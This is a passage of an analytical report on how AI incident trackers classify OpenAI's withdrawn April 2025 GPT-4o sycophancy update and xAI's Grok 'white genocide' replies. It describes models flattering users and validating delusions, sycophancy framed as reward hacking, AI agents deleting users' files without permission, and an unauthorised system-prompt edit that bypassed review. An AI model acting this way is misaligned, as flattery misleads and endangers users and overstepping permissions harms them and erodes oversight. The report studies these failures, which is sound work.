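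Another entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* from November 2025, comes closest to recording the withdrawn update. Its rationale attributes mental health crises, hospitalisations and "three confirmed deaths" to "the ChatGPT update", and adds that the system's design "prioritized engagement over safety". In this entry, the cause is a design choice delivered through an update, and the harm types are death and psychological harm.

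The rationale does not give the update's date or the model's name, and the summary omits the update. If the update was the version that OpenAI withdrew in April, the dates of the known cases mostly contradict the claimed link, since Adam Raine died before the rollout and Irwin's worst conversations came after the rollback. The rationale also treats wrongful death lawsuits as evidence that "further confirms" the link, although a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations.

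The same confusion recurs in the OECD's entry on Michael Lines, which gives the rationale "the lawsuit and reported facts confirm realized harm". His suicide attempt was a real harm, but his complaint cannot confirm that ChatGPT caused it. The OECD's definition of an incident has no separate category for alleged harm, so the model treated the allegation as established. The AI Incident Database handles this better because its definition begins with the word "alleged".

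The entry that most clearly mentions training is OECD's *AI Chatbots Prioritize User Satisfaction Over Truth, Leading to Systematic Misinformation* (2025), dated 16 November 2025, which covers a study from Princeton and the University of California, Berkeley, on chatbots that give misleading answers to please users. Its rationale gives the cause as "development and use (specifically the RLHF training process)". OpenAI gave a similar explanation in May, when it blamed training on users' feedback.

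Two of the five articles in that entry were classified as incidents, two as complementary information and one as a hazard. The methodology page does not explain how the software breaks a tie. The software labelled the event an incident, perhaps because complementary information does not count in the vote.

In spring 2026 the monitor recorded several entries on sycophancy research. OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds* (2026) covers a Stanford-led study of 11 leading chatbots, evidently *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). They studied the general population because earlier work had concentrated on people already vulnerable to manipulation or delusion. The monitor attributed the harm to "the AI systems' outputs". It also attributed harm to outputs in *AI Chatbots Reinforce Harmful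 Behaviors and Ignore Commands*, which covers similar research. In *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks*, on studies by MIT and Stanford, it attributed the harm to the use of the chatbots "in providing overly agreeable responses".

These rationales correctly identify sycophancy but do not explain what caused it, possibly because the studies summarised in the entries were not about causes.

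The OECD entry *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation*, dated 29 April 2026, is an exception because the study was about training. University of Oxford researchers found that chatbots trained to sound warmer were up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs. The entry's rationale cites "development and use (training for warmth)", and its summary calls the training a "design choice". Both descriptions are reasonable, since developers choose what to train for. They also fit OpenAI's April 2025 update, although OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter people.

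### Whether the label depends on a victim

The entries can be compared on three points: whether they report a victim, what label they have, and what cause their main rationale gives.

| Date | Subject | Reported victims | Label | Cause in the main rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Hallucinations in o3 and o4-mini | None | Hazard | Malfunction |
| May 2025 | Users' spiritual delusions | Several, unnamed | Incident | Outputs |
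| August 2025 | Allan Brooks | One, named | Incident | Outputs, called a malfunction |
| November 2025 | Crises after a ChatGPT update | Several, including three deaths | Incident | Update and design choice |
| November 2025 | Study of answers that please users | None | Incident | Training |
| March 2026 | Study of flattery in 11 chatbots | None identified | Incident | Outputs |
| April 2026 | Study of training for warmth | None identified | Incident | Training |

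The monitor labelled every entry with a reported victim an "incident", but its labels for the other entries varied. It labelled the hallucination entry a hazard because nobody had reported harm, but it labelled the three studies incidents even though they identified nobody who had been harmed by acting on a chatbot's answer. The table compares different faults, so it cannot show that the monitor would label the same behaviour differently. The hallucination articles do show this, because the software gave the same finding all three labels.

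The definition allows this because it sets no minimum for "harm to communities". If a false or flattering answer harms the community by itself, every chatbot fault that reaches the public is an incident. The rationale for the study of answers that please users follows this reading, as do several of the articles on hallucinations. If harm requires someone to rely on the answer, most of these events are at most hazards. The withdrawn update was an incident on the first reading and a hazard on the second. If the software treated the rollback as a company's response to a problem, it was complementary information and did not belong in the monitor.

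Researchers' tests raise the same difficulty. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) describes a study that used simulated patients, a method similar to how testers probed GPT-4o in April. The monitor labelled it an incident, partly citing a lawsuit over the suicide of someone who had not taken part in the study.

The label is more predictable when a company has not yet released anything. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) concerns a planned feature that OpenAI delayed after advisers warned of unhealthy emotional attachment and failures in age checks. According to the rationale, it "could plausibly lead to significant psychological harm", the wording for a hazard. If the testers' doubts about GPT-4o had reached the press before the rollout, the monitor might have labelled that update a hazard too. OpenAI disclosed them only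 on 2 May, after withdrawing the model.

The monitor can also record a model's withdrawal as part of an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), dated 13 February, reports that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o after eight lawsuits. The rationale describes the retirement as a response to the harms, "not merely a complementary update", and cites the model's "overly validating responses" as the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for much the same behaviour, but there were no lawsuits over it.

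### Causes that fit only in the rationale

The fixed fields on these entries cover the AI principles at stake (such as safety or accountability), the industry, the affected people, the harm types, the business function and the system's task. Some pages also have a severity field, labelled "AI incident" or "AI hazard". No field records a cause, and neither does any category in the older method. The definition separates development, use and malfunction, but the monitor does not store which one applied.

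The monitor therefore records a cause only if the rationale or the summary mentions it, but these fields can include details that the MIT codes on AI Incident Database entries cannot. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to "malfunction and misalignment" in how the model interpreted users' instructions and permissions. The summary of OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Contributed to Alabama Woman's Suicide* (2026) includes the family's claim that design flaws put engagement ahead of safety. The database's coded entries on similar cases have only "AI, unintentional, post-deployment".

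The rationales are hard to compare because the software uses terms flexibly. It uses "malfunction" for a flattering answer, a high rate of false statements and a deleted database, and it switches between "design", "training" and "outputs" without defining them. Anyone counting the incidents that began in training would have to read every rationale and interpret its wording. The count would also depend on which article supplied the main rationale.

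When an entry merges several stories, even the fields it does have become harder to interpret. OECD's *AI Sycophancy and Rising Vulnerabilities Lead to Social and Cybersecurity Harms* (2026) combines a Stanford study of sycophancy with a report of a 34.6 per cent rise in AI-related security vulnerabilities. It covers both chatbots that reinforce harmful behaviour and AI agents that delete files without permission, and its harm types include economic and property damage. Those harm types almost certainly refer to the agents, but a reader who filters by them would find an entry that is half about sycophancy.

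Splitting one event into several entries is just as common. According to the methodology page, articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Raine's death has an entry dated 27 August, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025). It apparently appears again three days later in OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025), beside the case of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI's reply to the parents' lawsuit led to a third entry in November. Police killed Alexander Taylor in April, but OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) is dated 25 June. The dates evidently follow news coverage, so a cluster of entries in one month doesn't show that a model behaved worse that month.

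The OECD has published accuracy figures only for the older system. In a test on 245 real incidents and 94 similar stories that were not incidents, that system detected incidents with an F1 score of 90 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the system's positive answers that were right with the share of real cases that it found. For identifying the type of harm, the score was 57. The current language models may do much better. The OECD says it does not verify the information from news outlets.

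The monitor is more reliable as a measure of what the press covers. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it this way, grouping reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of coverage changes. For that purpose, a second entry on the same death is useful because it shows that newspapers returned to the story.

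## Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, a chatbot fault with its own entry

About two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, xAI's chatbot Grok developed a fault that the AI Incident Database did record. People on X, the social network that xAI owns, can tag Grok under any post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide in many of these replies, whatever the user had asked. The South African government calls the claim unfounded, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database.

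One user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary received an explanation of "white genocide" and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Gizmodo tagged Grok under an old post about a puppy, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about farm murders that described the claim as highly contested and challenged by official data and courts. The Guardian reported other replies in which Grok claimed that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide as real.

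### What xAI said it had changed

The Verge's *Grok’s white genocide fixation caused by ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025) says the episode lasted "a few hours", while 404 Media says it went on all afternoon. Someone then deleted many of the replies, so outsiders can't count them. TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025) mentions dozens of posts.

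xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted an explanation late on Thursday, which VentureBeat printed. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to the company, there had been "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review of prompt edits. The company reversed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

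xAI did not disclose who made the change, why, or what the added instruction said. It implied that an employee was responsible without stating it. CNN's report attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but in VentureBeat's account the phrase comes from a joking reply by Grok. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also reports as the company's position that an employee made the update.

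Before xAI explained the replies, Grok told Fortune (2025) that an instruction from its creators had caused them. This is slightly better evidence than ChatGPT's confession in the Irwin case, because a chatbot receives its system prompt as text and can repeat it. Grok's remark about a rogue employee is much weaker evidence, since a prompt is unlikely to contain an account of who tampered with it.

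The company's account is plausible. The replies started abruptly, returned to the same song and the same murder statistics, and stopped within hours, as they would if someone had added an instruction and then deleted it. The account also fits an earlier case. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. But xAI's post doesn't explain why an instruction about one political topic affected answers about baseball and puppies. The instruction may have been worded too broadly, or the model may have applied it too broadly, and the missing text would probably show which.

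### Entry 1072 and its codes

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*, in a copy dated 7 July 2026, has 22 reports and gives the incident date as 14 May 2025. According to its two-sentence description, Grok reportedly inserted "unsolicited references" to white genocide into unrelated conversations, which introduced inflammatory, racially charged content into neutral threads. The entry lists X users, Black South Africans and "public discourse integrity" as the harmed parties and names no individual.

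Neither the title nor the description mentions the system prompt, the unauthorised change or xAI's explanation. The entries on GPT-4o users also describe only what the chatbot told people. The cause is much easier to find in the linked reports, where a reader can learn xAI's version just by skimming the headlines. Ten of the 22 headlines mention an unauthorised change, an employee or tampering, and an eleventh quotes Grok's claim that it had been instructed.

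The machine-assigned codes come closer to the cause than the description does. They are subdomain 3.1 (false or misleading information), human, intentional and post-deployment. "Human" is the less common choice in the database. "Intentional" fits the definition on the AI Incident Database's taxonomy page, which gives the example of an AI that someone deliberately programs to exhibit bias. "Post-deployment" is also correct, because the edit happened after deployment.

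These codes still give little information about the type of cause. A voice-cloning scam would get the same three cause codes, and an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker coded 51 per cent of all incidents as intentional. The codes cannot separate an insider who edits a prompt from an outsider who tricks the chatbot. They also cannot show that the fault was probably only partly intentional. Whoever added the instruction wanted a particular answer about South Africa, but presumably did not want it in replies to unrelated posts, such as a picture of a puppy.

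### The same chatbot two months later

In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X. The AI Incident Database's editors opened a separate entry for these replies, *Incident 1146*, and listed it as similar to the May entry. The two entries' codes differ in every field except timing.

| | May 2025, entry 1072 | July 2025, entry 1146 |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | 3.1, false or misleading information | 1.2, exposure to toxic content |
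| Entity | Human | AI |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| xAI's explanation | Unauthorised edit to the system prompt | Update to an "upstream code path" |

xAI traced the July replies to an update on the night of 7 July that had made Grok deviate from its intended behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Somebody at the company presumably wrote that update too. So both faults began with a change to the software around the model, yet the entity is human in one entry and AI in the other.

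The difference in intent is easy to defend, because nobody claimed that whoever wrote the July update wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The difference in entity probably arose because the classifier followed the coverage. None of the 34 headlines under the July entry mentions an employee or an unauthorised change, while several repeat Musk's claim that users had manipulated Grok.

Musk also wrote that Grok had been "too eager to please", a phrase that would also have described GPT-4o in April. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated faults to both its training material and its instructions. The July entry includes neither explanation, only the remedy, which was new content filters.

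### The OECD's version

The monitor has an entry dated 15 May, the OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025). It is labelled an "incident" and lists the harm types as psychological, human or fundamental rights, and public interest, and the affected party as the general public.

The rationale attributes the incident to a malfunction that "directly leads to harm to communities" through misinformation. The summary calls it a glitch and says user feedback and "backend adjustments" corrected it. Neither mentions the edited prompt. If xAI's account is right, "malfunction" is a doubtful word, because Grok was following an instruction, however clumsily. The word is doubtful for a flattering model for much the same reason.

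The entry also combines the "white genocide" replies with Grok's questioning of the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, so a reader would assume that one glitch produced both. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the second episode was connected with the prompt change.

The rationale adds that the article referred to similar problems with other chatbots, without naming them. The GPT-4o rollback, then two weeks old, is an obvious candidate. If so, the withdrawn update appears in the monitor only as background to an incident involving another company's chatbot.

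### The two events compared

| | GPT-4o update | Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Default model of a service with 500 million weekly users | Dozens of posts, by TechCrunch's account |
| Duration | About five days | A few hours |
| Setting | Private conversations | Public replies |
| Named victim | None | None, though the database lists harmed groups |
| Developer's explanation | Two posts, the second detailed but hedged | One short post, definite but without the instruction's text or author |
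| Type of cause | Mainly a tendency produced by training | An edited instruction |
| Entry in the AI Incident Database | None found | 1072 |
| OECD entry | None found | Incident |

The GPT-4o update had a stronger claim to an entry than the Grok fault because of its scale and duration. The two causes were also more alike than the row on causes suggests, since a system message played some part in the GPT-4o fault too. But OpenAI had to do more than rewrite that message, whereas xAI, as far as it has disclosed, only had to undo an edit.

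### Why Grok got an entry

Neither event had a named victim, so the lack of one cannot explain why Grok's replies have an entry and the GPT-4o update does not. This weakens the argument that the update was left out because it failed the database's definition of an incident. Under a strict reading of the editors' current rule for chatbots, it is doubtful that Grok's replies would qualify either. Since the editors accepted harm to groups and to public discourse for Grok, they could have accepted harm to ChatGPT users for the update.

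The political subject probably helped the Grok replies get their own entry, mainly because a false claim about racial persecution supplies an identifiable group to list as harmed, while flattery does not. The replies also came at a tense moment. The United States had just admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees, and Musk had shared a video about murdered white farmers the day before the replies began. But incidents without a political subject also got entries. Atherton's roundup for the same two months includes entry 1026, on several language models that allegedly endorsed suicide during a "non-adversarial" venting session, and entry 1041, on Nomi chatbots that reportedly encouraged suicide and violence.

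Entry 1026 also weakens the explanation that Grok's fault got its own entry because it came from a single datable act. Entry 1026 is dated 12 April, and its title describes how several models responded, with no launch or edit behind it. The GPT-4o update had clearer dates. For Grok, the editors could take the date from the replies themselves, and their description leaves out the edit.

How the output looked seems to matter more. Anyone can see that a reply about South African farm murders under a puppy photograph is wrong, and Gizmodo could reproduce the fault with one short question. Excessive praise is harder to recognise. Whether "great instincts" is flattery depends on the user's work, and judging whether the April version was worse requires comparing it with the March one. The GPT-4o screenshots that were as startling as Grok's mostly came from testers who had first written a provocative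 message. With Grok, an innocent question was enough, so the objection that a tester had provoked the reply hardly arose.

The difference between the cases might lie in how the press framed them, not in how much attention they got. Willison (2025) called the GPT-4o fault "a big story" on 30 April and had already heard from several journalists. Altman admitted the GPT-4o problem during the first weekend, and much of the later coverage was about a company undoing its mistake. xAI said nothing for more than a day, so reporters could cover only the fault, and once xAI explained it they had a culprit to look for. A difference in framing would also fit the OECD's software, which often sets aside articles about a remedy. This doesn't prove the point, since VentureBeat had described the GPT-4o replies in alarming terms before the rollback finished.

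The type of cause was probably not decisive for either tracker, since both records of the Grok fault are about its outputs. The editors have also recorded a cause in training. Entry 1044 concerns "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless term that appeared in scientific papers, and its title traces the term to contaminated training data. The origin was the newsworthy part of that case. The contamination is also much more concrete than a change in the balance between reward signals, because a reader can see it as a particular phrase in a particular body of text.

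### What two cases cannot settle

The two events differ in subject, setting, duration, type of cause and the developer's response. Any of these differences, or an editor's workload in the last week of April, could explain the missing entry. The extra cases from the roundup help rule out strict requirements, such as a political subject, but they cannot show how much each feature matters.

Choosing Grok because it has an entry also biases the comparison. A fair test would start from every chatbot fault that the press covered that spring, including those the editors rejected or never considered, and check which features the recorded ones share. The editors' reasons for opening entry 1072 would also help, but the public page does not give them.

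The comparison of causes relies on xAI's and OpenAI's own accounts, which outsiders cannot fully check. The contrast between an edited instruction and a trained tendency would be much weaker if the Grok edit turned out to be authorised, or if the GPT-4o system message contributed more to the sycophancy than OpenAI suggested.

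## Coding the withdrawn update by hand, and what the categories leave out

Searches found no tracker entry on the withdrawn update, so it has to be coded by hand to see how the existing categories would treat it. Most of the facts come from OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025, and some about the launch come from the *Times* interviews. In several fields, a careful coder could defend two or three answers, depending on which fact they prioritize.

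### The MIT fields

The AI Incident Database's page on the MIT scheme gives examples for each field, which help more than the one-line definitions on the entries.

The entity could be coded as AI, because GPT-4o wrote the replies, or as human, because OpenAI's staff chose to train on thumbs-up ratings and then to launch the model despite their testers' doubts. The choice depends on which cause the sources present as the main one. VentureBeat's article of 28 April was about a chatbot's alarming replies, which supports coding the entity as AI. Once OpenAI's post is among the sources, human is the better answer, because the post was about changes the company had made and a launch it regretted.

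Timing is harder to code because both the pre-deployment and post-deployment codes fit. The example for the pre-deployment code is a weakness that a programming error leaves in a model, and a tendency caused by badly balanced rewards is similar. The post-deployment code fits because users encountered the behaviour only after the rollout began.

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year, and the ratings came from people who were using it. "Before deployment" is therefore true of the new version but not of the product whose users helped to train it. A coder could instead use the scheme's third value, "Other", which covers risks that may occur both before and after deployment, but only 8 of the 988 coded entries have it.

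Intent is the easiest field to code. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended, and its staff had expected a subtle change. The definition's example of an unintentional risk, a system that picks up biases from incomplete training data, closely matches this case. OpenAI wanted people to like the new model, and they did, but nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted it to approve of a user's delusions.

The subdomain has three candidates:

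- 5.1, on overreliance, fits the emotional over-reliance that OpenAI named as a risk. But nobody has identified a user who became dependent on this version during its five days.
- 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness, mentions areas that need moral reasoning, and advising someone about a family quarrel needs some. The update's fault was fairly constant, though, since it flattered almost everybody.
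- 7.1, on goals in conflict with human ones, has a definition that includes behaviour people introduce during development, and names reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

The heading of 7.1 refers to an AI "pursuing its own goals", which is much narrower than the text beneath it. A coder who reads only the heading will probably skip 7.1.

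OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce much of the harm quickly, and this helps to choose between 7.1 and 7.3. New instructions cannot give a model an ability it lacks, so if the change worked, GPT-4o could already give less flattering answers but had learned not to, which favours 7.1. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI published no measurement of the change, and a prompt can make a model sound curt without improving its judgement.

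With intent fixed, two possible entities, three timings and three subdomains give 18 combinations. Two careful coders could agree on intent and nothing else.

### The OECD label

Under the OECD monitor's definition, "hazard" is the better label for the update, because OpenAI named risks but no injured person. However, the monitor has counted the validation of false beliefs as harm in practice, for example in its entry on chatbots trained to sound warmer, which would support the label "incident".

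### CSET's two versions

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names two schemes besides MIT's. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the other, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), focuses on technical causes. Each scheme's contributors are responsible for it, so the database's editors do not necessarily decide which codes exist.

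The earlier version of CSET's scheme, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, has a field for causes within the AI system. The choices are specification, robustness and assurance. A coder picks specification when the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions" of its designer or operator.

That code describes the update very well, since sycophancy was against the Model Spec. It is broad enough to cover a badly worded rule or system prompt as well as a badly chosen training objective. But CSET's coders evidently found it usable, since they applied it to 45 of about 100 incidents, more than any other code.

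This field has no category for the missing sycophancy test. Assurance covers systems that people could not adequately monitor or control during operation, but OpenAI's lapse came before launch, and the company found the problem through monitoring within days.

Another field in the earlier version separates accidents from deliberate or expected outcomes. An outcome counts as expected if the system acted roughly as "at least one" of the people responsible for it had expected. Members of the Model Behavior team told the *Times* they had warned that HH, the withdrawn version, was too eager to validate users. If they count as responsible, the outcome was arguably expected. Accident is still the better code, because the team did not decide on the launch. The MIT scheme, however, has no comparable way to record that someone inside the company foresaw the problem.

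The later version no longer has a cause field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists dozens of fields, but none for a technical cause. The nearest is a free-text field for tools and methods, where "reinforcement learning" is a suggested entry. That would record how OpenAI trained the model, but not what went wrong. Another field covers whether someone developed or deployed the system to do the harm, and the answer for the update would be no.

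The later version handles harm better. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm needs an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link from that harm to the behaviour of an AI system. The update has no documented harm. CSET is more lenient than the database's 2026 guide for editors about who was harmed. An annotator may answer yes on this point if somebody could in principle identify the person, even if nobody has. A class of people can also qualify, such as "Twitter users", so "ChatGPT users" should too.

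The annotator also records whether users were testing the system under ordinary operating conditions. This record would have separated testers' provocative messages to GPT-4o from sincere conversations, a distinction that cannot be recorded with the MIT codes or the OECD's fixed fields.

According to the repository that CSET (2023) opened for its coding scheme and later updated, CSET applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. The GPT-4o update came ten months later, in 2025, so CSET's annotators did not code it.

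### Goals, Methods and Failures

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) write in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know an incident's exact causes. Their scheme, GMF, therefore lets annotators record a likely cause and mark how sure they are.

The annotator first identifies what the system was for, which news reports nearly always make clear, and then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. From those incidents and expert knowledge, the annotator infers which methods the system used, then which technical failures contributed. Each label is marked "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (more likely than not). The annotator also attaches a supporting passage from a report and can explain the reasoning in a comment.

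Annotators can assign more than one cause to an incident. In the first trial, on 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 3.78 technical failures to each. They marked just over half of all their labels as only potential.

For the GPT-4o update, the goal would be "Chatbot" and the technology "Transformer", both coded as known. The failure is harder to code. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows the five most used failure tags at each level of confidence, eight different tags in all. They include generalisation failure, distributional bias and underfitting, but none covers a badly chosen training objective. A less common tag may cover it. If not, an annotator could create one, such as "misspecified reward", because Pittaras and McGregor deliberately left the list open.

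Because OpenAI hedged its account, the annotator could justify marking that tag as potential. They could attach the sentence about the weakened primary signal, and add a second failure for the missing test if the scheme's technical focus allowed it. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledged that safe design also depends on organisational processes, and planned to add other perspectives later.

Probably nobody was applying GMF by 2025. Among the entries checked, the latest event with GMF applied is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 632*, about fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift in January 2024. Two of the database's entries from 2025 list only the MIT scheme: entry 1106, on chatbot delusions, and entry 957, on a fault in Instagram's recommendations. Two entries are too few to rule out a GMF label elsewhere in the year. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and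 colleagues, 2026) confirms that nobody has applied any one scheme across the whole database.

### The codes side by side

| Scheme and field | Defensible code | Fact in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, entity | Human | Staff added the reward signal and approved the launch |
| | AI | GPT-4o wrote the replies |
| MIT, timing | Pre-deployment | Training produced the tendency |
| | Post-deployment | Users met it after the rollout began |
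| | Other | Ratings from a deployed product shaped the next version |
| MIT, intent | Unintentional | OpenAI expected a subtle change |
| MIT, subdomain | 7.1, goals in conflict with human goals | Rewards favoured what the Model Spec prohibited |
| | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | OpenAI named emotional over-reliance |
| | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | The model gave poor advice on personal matters |
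| OECD, label | Hazard | OpenAI named risks but no injured person |
| | Incident | The monitor has counted validation of false beliefs as harm |
| CSET, earlier version, cause | Specification | The behaviour contradicted the Model Spec |
| CSET, later version, cause | No field | |
| GMF, technical failure | A new tag, marked potential | OpenAI called its account an early assessment |

The MIT codes that would best lead a reader to the training are "human", "pre-deployment", "unintentional" and 7.1. Of these, the four coded entries on GPT-4o users share only "unintentional". This isn't necessarily an error, because those entries concern harm to particular people, and 5.1 is a reasonable code for someone who trusted a chatbot too much.

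A fairer comparison is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 164*, which concerns a badly chosen objective. In early 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to encourage engagement between friends and family, using a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI) that gave heavy weight to re-shared posts. Company researchers allegedly found that this pushed publishers towards outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation and violent content spread. The GPT-4o update was closely similar, because in both cases a company chose a measure of what people responded to and got more of the wrong kind of content.

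The entry gives the metric in its title and the weighting in its description. The machine-assigned codes are 3.2 (pollution of the information ecosystem), AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The cause codes are the same as those on the GPT-4o entries. The editors had already described the cause as a faulty objective, but the classifier had no specific code for that.

The classifier can also code the entity as human, but its choices in that field are hard to predict. It coded the entity as AI and the intent as intentional for the Swift images, which users of a Telegram group circulated. If the editors opened an entry for the GPT-4o update, the classifier would probably code it as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, regardless of what OpenAI had written.

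### Misalignment or a quality-control failure

The choice between 7.1 and the other codes reflects a disagreement about what kind of event this was.

One view is that the update was a case of misalignment. Sanmi Koyejo treats sycophancy in general this way, and Georgetown Law reasons similarly about the April update, calling it an example of reward hacking because the system learned to please the customer immediately instead of helping. The trained model also favoured praise, although OpenAI had written, in Model Spec passages that Georgetown Law quotes, that the assistant should act like a firm sounding board for users' ideas, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

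OpenAI described the episode mainly as a failure of review. Its post of 2 May does not contain the word "misalignment", and all six improvements listed there concern testing, approval or communication. None of them changes a reward signal, although OpenAI had promised in its shorter post to refine its training techniques. On this view, training produces candidate models with various quirks, and the company must catch the bad ones before launch.

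People who favour this second account can object that GPT-4o did what it was rewarded for doing. OpenAI told the model in one document not to flatter users, then in effect rewarded it for answers they liked. A system that receives contradictory instructions and follows the stronger one has not developed aims of its own. They can also object to the term "reward hacking". User approval was a poor thing for OpenAI to measure, but the thumbs-up signal did measure it, and users did like the answers, so the model had no loophole to exploit.

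The usual reply is that misalignment comes about in this way, when developers write a reward that only roughly matches what they want and training follows it. If behaviour could not be misaligned because it had been rewarded, almost no trained behaviour would count as misaligned. The definition of 7.1 includes behaviour that people introduce during development, so a coder does not have to show that the model has desires or plans.

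A sycophancy test might have kept HH from users, but it would not have changed the training method that produced the sycophancy. The restored version, GG, had also passed OpenAI's checks, and according to the *Times* it was sycophantic too.

The quality-control side sees GG as evidence that the checks failed twice. Its best objection is that "misalignment" is too broad a term. If every departure from the Model Spec counts, so does a wrong date or a clumsy joke, and the code no longer distinguishes anything. Calling the model misaligned can also draw attention away from the people who set the weights and approved the launch.

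Researchers could settle part of this by showing the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If it criticised the stranger's plan and praised the user's, it could judge plans but was putting approval ahead of honesty. If it praised both, it might be bad at judging plans, and category 7.3 would fit better. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has withdrawn HH, and OpenAI has published no such result.

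On the present evidence, misalignment better explains why the model flattered people, while the failure of review better explains why the flattery reached so many of them. Georgetown Law holds both views, since it also argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely. A coder has to choose between the two explanations mainly because the MIT scheme, as the database displays it, allows only one subdomain.

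OpenAI's quality-control account fits that scheme less well, because no subdomain covers a developer's inadequate testing. Subdomain 6.5 covers weak regulation and oversight mechanisms. Subdomain 6.4 covers unsafe releases that result from competition, but nobody has shown that competition caused this one. A coder who accepted OpenAI's account could record it only in the entity field.

### A change in a rate

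Even with perfect cause codes, a learned disposition would be hard to record, because an entry normally describes something that happened to somebody on a particular date. A learned disposition changes how often a model behaves in a certain way over millions of conversations, and any one of them might have gone the same way before the change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people tell a chatbot they have stopped taking their medication, and the updated model congratulates 5 per cent of them. How many of those responses the update caused depends on how often the earlier version would have done the same.

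| Earlier version congratulates | Updated version congratulates | Extra cases in 10,000 | Extra cases as a share of the updated version's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 300 | 60 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 5 per cent | 100 | 20 per cent |

The share in the last column is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁, where *p*₀ is the earlier rate and *p*₁ the new one. This assumes that the update added congratulations and removed none. In the first row, the update caused 300 of the 500 bad replies, but nobody could say which 300. It would be correct to blame ChatGPT in an entry about one of those 500 users, but blaming the update would be a guess. If GG was nearly as sycophantic as HH, the real case is closer to the second row, and most of the bad replies would have happened without the update.

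An entry could record such a change if it gave the two versions, the test messages and the rate for each version. OpenAI has published no such rate for HH, so an editor in May 2025 could only have written "more than before".

Sidhu and colleagues list a version of this problem among the field's open questions. They ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people. The AI Incident Database partly addresses this with "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, grouped under the first reported case. Variants need no outside press coverage, so individual users could in principle add their own conversations with GPT-4o. But there has to be a first case to group them under, and someone has to judge that the causes are the same, which the invented example shows is difficult.

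The AI Incident Database's editors have found ways to fit tendencies into entries. *Incident 263*, on YouTube's recommendations, uses one user, Caleb Cain, as its example. A 2019 newspaper article described his radicalisation, and the entry lists both him and "YouTube young male users" as harmed. It is dated 1 September 2015, although a recommendation system is unlikely to start favouring extreme videos on a single day. The classifier put the incident under malicious actors and misuse but coded the cause as AI and unintentional, which is an odd combination.

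The Facebook entry lists only groups as harmed parties, namely Facebook's users and content creators, and its single report is a newspaper article about what company researchers had found. The February 2025 entry on Instagram also lists only groups, and its description mentions that Meta confirmed the fault and apologised. An entry titled "ChatGPT Allegedly Validated Users' Delusions Following Use of Thumbs-Up Reward Signal" would have looked normal beside these.

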